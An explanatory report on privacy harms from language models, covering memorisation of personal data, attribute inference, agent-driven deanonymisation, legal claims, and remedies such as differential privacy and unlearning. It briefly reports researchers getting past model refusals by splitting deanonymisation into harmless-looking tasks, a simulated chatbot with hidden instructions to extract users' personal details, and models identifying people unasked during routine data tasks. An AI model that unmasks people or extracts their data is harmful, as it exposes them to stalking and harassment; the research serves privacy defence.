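Even evidence that a model memorised books can mislead a court. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper from the same year that reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. That figure included matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the text. Cooper accepts that the paper also found genuine reproduced passages hundreds of words long. He says he went public because current and prospective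 plaintiffs wanted to cite the paper in copyright suits.

Cooper is also an author of the other three studies described so far. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote two of them, has represented AI companies in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026. So much of the case for strict proof comes from a small group of people. But the 50-token convention is widely used, and anyone can check the OLMo experiment because the model's training data are public.

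### Phone numbers and email addresses

Popular novels are likely to appear in training data many times, but a private person's phone number may appear only once. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters, using seven models whose training data included the Enron emails, a public archive of about half a million messages from the collapsed energy company. They sent each model thousands of prompts and checked every email address and phone number in the answers against the archive.

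Most of the results were invented. In a typical run of 5,000 prompts, one model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, produced 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were real addresses from the archive. Of 939 apparent phone numbers, 15 were real. The next table pools all 63 runs and shows how the chance of recovering a detail rose with how often it appeared in the training data.

| Appearances in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
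|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 14 to 49 (phone numbers: 14 to 45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phone numbers: 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

Larger models also leaked more. When four models that differed only in size were given prompts containing no text from real emails, the number of real email addresses per run rose from 6 at 160 million parameters to 263 at 1.4 billion. But the largest model in the study had 6 billion parameters and dates from 2021, and Enron was the only source of personal data. The models may have guessed some addresses from the usual name pattern, so the counts include any real person's address that came out, whether or not it was memorised.

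*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* traced most apparent leaks in 32 languages to clues in the prompts rather than to memorisation. Even with the clues left in, the largest model tested completed only 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers when given the text that preceded them in training. The correct phone numbers usually followed a nearly identical number, such as a fax line that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers gave only a person's name or other details, nearly all the correct phone numbers were in Russian, and the digits were already in the person's email address. About 80% of the correct email addresses were at Gmail, and most could be worked out from the person's name.

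The researchers conclude that the practical risk is small. They also asked the largest model for lists of phone numbers without naming anyone, and got 2,074 real ones. They consider this negligible because it was only 0.28% of the output. That is reasonable as a measure of how efficiently an attacker could collect numbers, but someone who gets calls from strangers is harmed however many invented numbers the model also produced. The models are also old, and have between 560 million and 13 billion parameters.

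The best-controlled evidence comes from the *Hubble* models (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). The researchers inserted biographies made from a template into the training text and chose at random whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The biographies that appeared zero times served as controls. When a biography appeared 16 times, a model with 8 billion parameters supplied a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography, but did much worse if it contained only the name. A former partner who already knows a lot about someone is therefore a greater threat than a stranger who knows only their name.

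This result is consistent with the findings on prompt clues. A prompt can help a model by giving away part of the answer, or by resembling the text from which the model learned the answer. A person's birthplace does not reveal their birthday, but including it in the prompt may help the model recall a memorised biography that contains both.

Another Hubble experiment used reworded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. The model could still supply the details, and when the biographies were repeated many times, it did better when given only the person's name than the model trained on exact copies. Removing exact duplicates may therefore leave a person's details in the model, and a test for exact passages may not find them.

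Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorised more, that the same number of copies had less effect in a larger body of training text, and that a model could forget biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training. Commercial models are much larger than Hubble's and are trained on far more text (Llama 3 had about 30 times as much as the largest Hubble model). The larger size would tend to increase memorisation and the extra text would tend to reduce it, so Hubble's results can't be scaled up to estimate how often a commercial model would leak a phone number.

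### What a claimant would need

Fernando, the Spanish engineer, would struggle to prove that a model had memorised his nine-digit phone number. The model could have memorised it from an old listing, or learned only how Spanish numbers usually begin and filled in the rest. Suppose a company owns 10,000 numbers that share the same opening digits, and 4,000 of them are in use. A model that had learned only those opening digits and filled in the rest at random would produce a real person's number 40% of the time.

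Fernando's lawyers might ask an expert to compare the probability the chatbot assigns to his number with the probabilities it assigns to 999 similar numbers that were not in the training data. If his ranked first, p would be 0.001, but this would be misleading because he is complaining about a number the chatbot produced, and such a number is likely to rank high even if the chatbot invented it. The conformal test requires the researcher to choose the controls in the same way as the tested item, so the controls should be other numbers that the chatbot produced and that were certainly not in its training data. Only the developer could easily identify these.

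A phone number can still be good evidence. If a model reliably gave the right nine digits for a named person, and they could not be worked out from the prompt or a pattern, it would be very unlikely to have guessed them. The claimant would then have to rule out retrieval. The table shows who normally holds the evidence.

| What the claimant must show | Best evidence | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
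| The chatbot gave out the detail | A record of the conversation | The user who asked, and the developer |
| It did not come from a live page | Search logs, or the same question with search switched off | The developer |
| It was in the training data | A search of the training data | The developer |
| The model did not guess it | Its probability compared with matched controls | The developer, or anyone if the model can be downloaded |

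Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) say in *Private Memorization Editing* that researchers underestimate privacy leaks when they can't see the training data. For that reason, the team tested only GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which are old, small models with public training data. Claimants can't choose which model leaks their details, so they may have to prove a leak from a model whose training data they can't see.

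Membership inference uses statistical methods to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. The cue-controlled study tried eight such methods on text containing email addresses, and on average they did little better than chance. A claimant suing the maker of a closed commercial model would therefore need discovery to prove memorisation.

### Do a model's weights contain personal data?

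A claimant who proved memorisation would still face the legal question of whether the model itself holds personal data or only produces it when prompted. People in Europe can ask for their personal data to be erased. If a model's weights count as personal data, an erasure request might require the developer to alter the model as well as block certain answers.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), that language models store no personal data. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, the authority concluded that keeping a model is therefore not processing under the GDPR. People could still ask for the correction or deletion of a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US,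 EU Approach* (2024) quotes the authority's reason, that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". On this view, according to the legal site datenrecht.ch, unlawful training does not automatically affect whether a company may use the model.

That position is hard to reconcile with the evidence from extraction. A model that reliably reproduces a biography must encode it in some form, even if no one can locate it. The position is stronger for text that appeared only once in the training data, which usually can't be recovered. Another German authority, in Baden-Württemberg, took a different view in October 2024. It said that numbers in an AI system can identify a person, so providers must assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data from the system, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data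 in relation to AI*.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that these authorities should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the data of people in the training set directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used (EDPB, 2024).

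This test resembles the distinction between memorised and extractable text. The risk would probably be insignificant for an address with a probability of 10⁻²¹, but not for one that came out one time in seven. The test also covers data obtained unintentionally, so a developer can't consider only skilled attackers. A few refusals wouldn't prove that a model is anonymous, since Ahmed and colleagues extracted more from GPT-4.1 by changing their approach. A victim doesn't have to show that a leak has happened, but the test leaves open how many attempts an authority should consider reasonable.

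Copyright lawyers similarly disagree about whether a model contains a copy of the works it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find a copy only where extracting the work is straightforward. They note that a Munich court ruled in late 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator.

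California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. On its face, the test is what a system can output, so a regulator may not need to prove how the system obtained the data. But AB 1008 doesn't help Californians sue, because private lawsuits under the Act use a narrower definition of personal information, which the amendment left unchanged.

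## Can a lawsuit reach what a model infers about a person?

The dispute over whether a model contains personal data concerns facts that the model learned in training. A model can also reveal a fact that no document states. Suppose a woman posts on a gardening forum as Fernleaf. In separate posts, she writes that she still jumps when the one o'clock gun goes off, complains about marking Advanced Higher essays, and mentions that she left university twenty years ago. Edinburgh Castle fires a gun at one o'clock on most days, Advanced Highers are Scottish school exams, and most people graduate in their early twenties, so Fernleaf is probably a teacher in Edinburgh in her early forties. A model that concludes this from her posts is performing attribute inference.

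### How accurately models guess

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) published the first comprehensive study, *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and labelled eight attributes by hand, including age, occupation, location and income. Nine models then guessed the attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4, the most accurate, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). The labelling took the researchers about 112 hours, and they estimated that a model did the same work 240 times as fast and at a hundredth of the cost.

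The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the researchers' own conclusion, which they reached with the help of forum names and sometimes a search engine, without asking the Reddit users. The figures therefore measure how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader. The researchers also chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details and dropped any label they were unsure of, so the results are weak evidence about people who leave few clues.

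Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the comments, and found that they had memorised only a few common links and quotations. After a commercial anonymisation tool blanked out places, names, dates and numbers, GPT-4 still got the commenter's location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%, because local phrases and habits remained in the text.

Models can also infer where a photograph was taken. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models that accept images. The models did poorly on ordinary street views but reached 61% accuracy on pictures resembling social media posts. In *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), most of the 13 models tested were better than non-experts at working out where personal photos were taken.

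### From clues to a name

Knowing that Fernleaf teaches in Edinburgh leaves thousands of candidates, but deanonymisation narrows them to one named person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), gave the wrong name for 25 and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

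A second experiment started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The researchers set the system to answer only when it was confident enough for 99% of its matches to be right. They compared it with an older statistical method, which other researchers had used in 2008 to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings. The older method found 0.1% of the people, and the method using language models found 45.1%. Most of the gain came from the models' reasoning about a shortlist of candidates, since comparing the profiles' text without that step found only 4.4%.

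Lermen and colleagues say that their test profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, since people who link to their LinkedIn page may not care much about anonymity. They expect the system to identify a smaller share of people in real use but to be no less accurate in its matches, because it can decline to answer when the evidence is weak. How much a person posts also matters. When they split Reddit users' film comments into two sets and tried to match them, they found 3.1% of users whose sets had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more, at 90% precision.

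In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026) took the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and identified the publication in six of them. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author and so identified the interviewee.

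The interviewees' true identities aren't available for the real interviews, so errors are hard to count. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, therefore generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. They tried 15 combinations of models and settings, and the best five combinations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. In a smaller sample of interviews that the models had found identifiable, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% after software had masked names and places. These people all had web pages about themselves, so the rates don't apply to the general public. In the 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li found 43 matches (3.4%) that remained consistent under repeated checking.

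### No record to delete

Even if a developer deleted all of Fernleaf's posts from its training data, or made the model unlearn them, a user could still paste them into a chat and get the same answer. Besides the posts, the model needs only the facts that Edinburgh has a one o'clock gun and that Scottish pupils take Advanced Highers, and no privacy law would require a developer to delete those facts.

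This is less true of well-documented people. In the AgentDoxx tests, three models that anyone can download named the right person in 15% to 28% of interviews without web search, so they had learned something about those people in training. Removing that information might prevent some identifications, but two of these models could also identify many of the other people by searching the web.

The harm comes from making investigations cheaper. As Lermen and colleagues note, their system uses the same signals that a skilled investigator would notice. Fernleaf was safe as long as finding her took a day's work that nobody thought worthwhile. If it costs $4, someone who lost an argument with her can do it. A court would find no leaked record, because she posted every clue herself. Her claim would have to be about combining the clues or telling someone the result.

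Unlike Fernando, the Spanish engineer, she would not have to prove where the answer came from, because a record of the conversation would show that a company's system had named her. But she might not find out until a stranger appeared outside her school, and even then she might never connect him with a chatbot. So the chance that the company pays (q in the economic model) would be very low.

### Who is the wrongdoer?

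The person who asks a chatbot to unmask Fernleaf is the obvious wrongdoer if he means to harass her, but he may be anonymous or have no money, and suing him gives the developer no reason to change anything. The company that deploys the model decides whether the model can search the web, what standing instructions it receives and what an output filter blocks. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests. One company often does both jobs, as Google does with Gemini, but a start-up can build a product on a model that someone else trained.

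A deployer would be plainly at fault if it deliberately used a chatbot to pry personal facts out of real users. Staab and colleagues simulated such a chatbot, a friendly one with hidden instructions to find out its users' age, sex and place of residence. Its guesses were right 59.2% of the time, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal these facts.

Whoever published the text may also be responsible. When Li told Anthropic about the identified scientists, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workforce, another group in the same dataset, assured people that nobody would attribute their answers to them personally. If a model identified someone from that group, they might have a simpler claim against the publisher, for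 breaking that promise, than against the model's maker.

Users are hardest to blame when they never asked the model to identify anyone. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two small tables of invented records, one anonymised, with exactly one person appearing in both. The researchers asked ordinary business questions, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, and the models often identified the person anyway. They repeated the test with a standing instruction to protect privacy.

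| Model | Identified the person unasked | With the privacy instruction | Task score without and with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 0.97, 0.92 |
| o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 0.82, 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 0.87, 0.77 |

Each percentage comes from 60 artificial cases, and real records would be messier. Still, the user did nothing wrong in any of the cases, and the company running the model could have prevented most of the identifications by adding a few sentences to its instructions.

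### American claims

Fernleaf would struggle to win a claim for intrusion upon seclusion, because courts rarely treat reading public posts as prying. Her case would be stronger if the user had fed the model her private messages. The company has another defence, because it answered an automated request and had never heard of her.

Her best American authority is probably *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The Supreme Court held that a compiled criminal record deserves privacy protection even if each entry is public in some courthouse, because few people would collect them all. The case concerned a freedom of information request, not a private suit for damages, but it supports the argument that gathering scattered public facts can itself cause harm.

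The tort of public disclosure of private facts fits her case poorly because she had published the clues herself. A court would probably not regard her job and city as private, since her colleagues and neighbours know both. Her claim would be stronger if the model had inferred an illness or her sexual orientation. She could argue that she had published the clues but not the conclusion, and the company would reply that any attentive reader could have drawn it. The tort also requires wide publicity, which would occur only if the user posted the answer to thousands of followers, and the user would then be the natural defendant.

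A wrong inference can support other claims. Defamation requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation, but only one other person needs to receive it. False light would again normally require wide publicity. Wen and Li looked at cases where a model had found the right person in its search results and then chosen someone else, and in 81.6% of them it named a specific wrong person. If the interview described breaking an employer's rules on AI, the wrong scientist could be blamed.

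Defamation claims protect a bystander whom a model wrongly names but not someone it names correctly, because truth is a defence. A developer that feared only suits over false statements could reduce its liability by making identifications more accurate, which would make the model more useful to a stalker.

Under product liability, Fernleaf would argue that the chatbot's design was defective. American courts often require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. The experiment by Ko and colleagues is the kind of evidence she would need, since the privacy instruction cut Claude's unrequested identifications by 70 percentage points and lowered its task score by only 0.05. The company could respond that, in the same study, the instruction cut Claude's task score from 0.99 to 0.45 when users asked it to find a specific person.

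Product liability also traditionally covers injury to people and property, not exposure of personal information. If a stalker found and attacked Fernleaf, she would have a physical injury, but the company would argue that the attacker's crime caused it. Europe's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but its preamble says that an infringement of privacy does not by itself trigger liability.

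### Inferences as personal data

Data protection law does not require publicity or offensive conduct. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that this includes opinions and assessments. A model's guess about Fernleaf can therefore be her personal data, even if it is wrong.

In August 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a Lithuanian ethics commission's online publication of officials' declarations of interests. The declarations named spouses and partners, which can reveal a person's sexual orientation. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, the court held that data from which someone can deduce sexual orientation belong to the GDPR's special categories. Companies may not process such data without a specific justification, such as explicit consent. The court later applied similar reasoning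 to an online pharmacy. Brooks explains in *May you inadvertently be processing special category data* that data allowing inferences about health count as special even if the business never intended to draw them.

In *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, Baker McKenzie interprets these rulings to mean that the mere possibility of such an inference is enough. The consequences for developers could be severe. In *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, Van Bael & Bellis warns that deleting sensitive fields from a database may not be enough, because machine learning can infer sensitive information from the remaining data.

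If text counts as sensitive whenever a model could infer something sensitive from it, then more text becomes sensitive each time models improve, until the special rules cover most of what people write about themselves. The IAPP article raises the question of where this reasoning would stop. Courts could limit it by applying the rules only when someone actually draws the inference. A chatbot company would then be processing sensitive data when its system answered a question about Fernleaf's sexual orientation, but not merely because her posts were in its training data.

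Fernleaf would still have to identify the responsible party. The GDPR places most duties on whoever decides why and how to use the data, and generally exempts people acting for purely personal purposes. A private user could claim the exemption, and the company could argue that the user had chosen the purpose. If both succeeded, nobody would be responsible for the inference.

California's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) concluded that consumers have a right to know the inferences a business has generated about them, unless an exception applies. WilmerHale's *California Office of the Attorney General Clarifies What Constitutes an Inference* (2022) explains that the business must have drawn the inference from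 personal information and used it to build a profile. A company whose chatbot answers one question about Fernleaf could argue that it has built no profile, even if the user has. Fernleaf also could not sue the company for refusing to tell her what it inferred, because consumers' right to sue covers only data breaches.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford proposed a broader right in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that European law gives people more control over the data they provide than over the conclusions companies draw from it. Their proposal covers high-risk inferences, meaning hard-to-verify inferences that invade privacy or damage reputation and that companies use for important decisions. A company would have to explain in advance why the data were an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference was relevant to the company's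 purpose, and whether the method was reliable. The person affected could then challenge the inference.

Wachter and Mittelstadt had in mind companies such as lenders and advertisers, which draw inferences for their own decisions. A chatbot developer can't foresee every question, but it could justify its policy on types of question, such as requests to name the owner of a pseudonymous account. The right would also avoid the problem that the clues were public, because a court would ask whether the inference was reasonable, not whether Fernleaf had kept her posts secret.

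### Can one company's refusal help?

Developers control what their models refuse, and their choices differ. When Grok gave out home addresses, three competitors refused comparable prompts. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), OpenAI makes its models decline some requests to identify where a photo was taken. Wen and Li gave 12 combinations of models and settings the same privacy instruction and tested them on 143 interviews. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. It fell to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only to 50.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and it rose from 42.7% to 47.6% for Llama 4 Maverick.

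A court could use such comparisons between models to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The company could not easily claim that prevention was impossible if a competitor's model refused the same request. Liability would also rest on an answer the company's own system gave, so nobody would have to reconstruct the training data. But courts would have to check more than whether the answer named the person. Of the answers that withheld the name, 58% still described the person in detail, in one case with enough about their institutions and post for a reader to search for them.

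The objection is that a determined user will try another model. Two of the five best performers in AgentDoxx, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, can be downloaded and run without the provider's safeguards. Li got past the safeguards of commercial models by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block deanonymisation, because it consists of ordinary requests to summarise, search and rank. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, add that developers can't remove a model's ability to reason without making it less useful. They conclude that protection often falls to the people who post.

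The economic case for liability is also weaker when users can switch to another model. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to find a former partner and it refuses. Its developer avoids all liability for those requests, but if 60 of the people then get the answer from another model, the refusal has prevented only 40% of the harm. The developer's saving therefore overstates the benefit to society, most of all when the law covers only a few companies.

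These studies don't show how many users would switch to another model after a refusal, because they measured only what models can do. Identification is dangerous because it takes so little effort, so even a refusal that adds only an hour's work restores some of the protection Fernleaf used to have. Someone who types a question in anger may not install another model. In the experiment by Ko and colleagues, the privacy instruction stopped nearly all of the identifications, and users would have had no reason to switch because nobody was trying to identify anyone.

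## What can a developer do about these harms, and what would liability reward?

Instructing a model to protect privacy is one of the last steps a developer can take. Much of what a model can reveal depends on earlier choices about which text to collect and how to train on it. Precautions differ in cost, effectiveness, and whether anyone outside the company could tell that the developer took them. The last difference matters in a lawsuit because a court can give credit only for precautions it has evidence of.

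### Choosing and cleaning the training data

The simplest precaution is to exclude risky text, such as people-search sites, leaked databases and users' private chats, from the training data. The developer then has less to train on, at a time when developers are paying publishers for text because they have already scraped most of the English-language web.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. OpenAI gave the most detail about its web data, saying that it used only freely and openly accessible information and excluded paywalled material and the dark web. Those rules would still allow data from a data broker's open page. Outsiders can't check such statements without seeing the data. A California law that took effect in 2026 requires developers to publish summaries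 of their training data, but King and colleagues expected it to achieve little because the summaries are general and the law is hard to enforce.

A developer that keeps a risky source can choose when in training to use it. In the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues found that models memorised more when the test passages appeared only in the last quarter of training than when they were spread throughout. They suggest training on sensitive data early, which reduces memorisation without discarding any of it. But developers usually train on users' chats last, during fine-tuning.

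A developer can also use software to find personal details, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses, in the text it keeps and delete them or replace them with placeholders. Microsoft was the only one of the six developers to say that it removes such details from users' chats before training. Amazon, Google and Meta did not say whether they removed or disguised personal data.

Removing identifiers from training data reduces leakage from fine-tuned models but does not necessarily end it, according to earlier work cited in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026). Saha and Sinha (2025) explain in *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* that even human annotators find anonymising text difficult, because it takes more than spotting a fixed list of items. GPT-4 could still infer the locations of many Reddit users after a commercial tool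 had masked their names and places. Identifying details also have to be removed before training, so a developer that discovers a missed one later must retrain the model to benefit from removing it.

Removing duplicates from the training data is cheap and sometimes improves the model. Deduplication software finds long passages that occur in more than one document and keeps one copy. Saha and Sinha cite evidence that a model's tendency to repeat a passage grows faster than the number of copies, and the Enron results are consistent with this.

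The usual deduplication software misses near-copies, which can still cause memorisation, and it would keep 50 different web pages that all list the same phone number. Developers also put copies back on purpose. When Google trained VaultGemma, a small model released in 2025, it drew more often on its better sources, so a single document could appear up to seven times.

### Differential privacy

Cleaning removes only what the software recognises. Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one record, whatever the record contains.

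Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one has an extra record, such as a page with a phone number on it. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Epsilon (ε) measures how much difference a page in the training data can make to the model, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If both were zero, training would be equally likely to produce any given model with or without the page, so nobody could learn anything about the page from the model. Leaving δ aside, studying the model can change someone's odds that the page was in the training data by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 2, that factor is about 7.4, so someone who started at 50% could become at most 88% sure, and someone who started at 1% could reach only 7%. At ε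 = 16 the factor is nearly nine million, so there is almost no guarantee, although real leakage may be much lower.

To achieve this, the training program calculates how each example would change the model's parameters, caps the size of that change, adds up the capped changes and mixes in random noise. The cap stops any one example from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

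*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes what was then the largest openly downloadable model trained from the start with differential privacy. It has 1 billion parameters, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 770 words, rather than each person or document, and repeated sequences count separately. By a standard rule, the guarantee for seven copies taken together weakens to ε = 14, which allows their presence to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 1.2 million. The protection is therefore strong for a phone number that appeared once and weak for one that appeared on dozens of pages.

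The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion, released 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easier school science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

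Sinha and colleagues estimate the loss at roughly five years of progress. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so differential privacy doesn't explain the whole gap. In return, the researchers found no memorisation when they tested about a million training passages with 50-token prefixes and suffixes, even counting near-matches. The same test detected memorisation in every other version of Gemma.

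The loss is greatest for rare facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the real articles. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for a version of GPT-2 released before the real articles existed. They also taught GPT-2 invented facts over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass, but with ε at 13 or below it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass.

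This is how the guarantee is meant to work, since the training program can't distinguish a rare fact about chemistry from a rare phone number. But Ramesh and colleagues found that the models filled the gaps with false statements. A model that never learned someone's number might therefore invent one that belongs to somebody else.

Some developers may prefer to apply differential privacy only in fine-tuning, which requires fewer resources. Sinha and colleagues warn that this leaves everything the model memorised in pre-training exposed and can create a false sense of security. Other methods also require fewer resources. *TRAP* (2026) tested one on student essays, job applicants' files and clinical reports, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. The method lowered the worst leakage with little loss of quality.

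An outsider can test a released model for memorisation, but can't tell from the model's answers whether the developer added the noise it claims. Checking ε would require the training code and the records of the training run.

### Refusal training

A developer can also fine-tune the model to refuse requests for private information, using either example requests paired with refusals or people's judgements that a refusal is better than disclosure. According to King and colleagues, Anthropic says it trains its models not to repeat personal data from the training set, even when a user asks for it.

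Having the model refuse requests for personal details costs little, and it works whether the detail comes from memory, a web page or inference. The main drawback is that the model may also refuse harmless requests. How well a remedy works depends on the type of data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared several remedies and found that preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, reduced leaks of names and addresses most reliably. An unlearning method called UnDial did particularly well on email addresses in one artificial dataset.

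A model that refuses to reveal information still holds it, so a persistent user may get it. Ahmed and colleagues overcame the refusals of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 when they extracted books. But refusals are easy to check, because anyone can ask a chatbot for a stranger's address, as Futurism did with Grok.

### Unlearning: retraining and its substitutes

If Fernando's number was in the training data and he asks the developer to remove it after training, the surest method is to delete every page that lists the number and train a new model from scratch. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that researchers often call this the "gold standard", but that it is often prohibitively expensive for large models.

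A developer can reduce the cost of deleting a record by planning ahead. Under a design called SISA, it trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their answers, so it has to retrain only the model that saw the deleted record. The developer must adopt SISA before the first training run, so it doesn't help with models already trained without it, and it remains very expensive at the scale of a modern chatbot.

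Approximate methods change the finished model instead. The simplest runs training in reverse. For a passage of tokens x₁ to x_T, ordinary training reduces the loss

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | all earlier tokens)],

which makes the passage more probable. Unlearning by gradient ascent increases L, which makes it less probable. Taken too far, this ruins the model, so developers usually limit the effect or train at the same time on text the model should keep. Other methods alter the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted text.

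Ruzzetti and colleagues edit a model's parameters so that a prompt that used to produce a real email address now produces a dummy such as "mail@domain.com". In some tests, this reduced successful extraction to zero without harming the model's general ability. The method requires knowing which training passage the model memorised, so the developer could use it but Fernando could not.

Bogen and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" covers two aims, removing data's influence from a model and suppressing certain outputs. Most methods for language models only suppress outputs. Even perfect removal would not guarantee that a model stops producing the output. A model that has learned what phone numbers look like can still produce a deleted one, and an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures could still draw Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures were people's own photographs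 of the character. A model could also infer someone's health from a user's prompt and what it had learned about similar people.

They also point out that the developer has to decide what to remove. If a woman asks a company to delete her pictures, it is unclear whether that includes family photographs or pictures with her in the background. Some of the researchers worked at Google and Microsoft, which benefit if courts expect little from unlearning. But many were academics, and the objections don't depend on who raises them.

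### How anyone would know that unlearning worked

Researchers usually compare the altered model with one retrained without the data. They check that the altered model has lost the target information and kept everything else, and that an observer can't tell which data the developer removed. The last check matters because a model that behaves strangely whenever someone mentions Fernando reveals that he asked for deletion.

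Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, added a fourth test, whether the developer can give the person evidence of the deletion. They tried eleven deletion methods on models that had learned facts about invented people, and none passed all four tests. Ten of the eleven failed to preserve what the model should have kept. Wei and colleagues tried three methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. All three weakened the model's knowledge of the biographies they were meant to remove, but they also damaged its knowledge of similar biographies that it should have kept.

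Tiwary and colleagues' evidence of deletion is the average drop in the log-probability of a passage's tokens from the old model to the new one, which the developer calculates. A drop of 6 means that each token is, on average, about 400 times less probable under the new model. If the drop is large for the deleted data and near zero for the rest, the developer can show that the change was largely confined to the data it meant to delete.

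Some methods left too small a gap, so the researchers trained those models further to widen it. They also built a system in which the original model drafts each answer and a check discards drafts that score badly. The system matched a fully retrained model on evidence of deletion and on hiding which data had been deleted, but the service would still run on a model that had memorised the data. A court that accepted the gap as proof that the data had been removed would be accepting something closer to an output filter.

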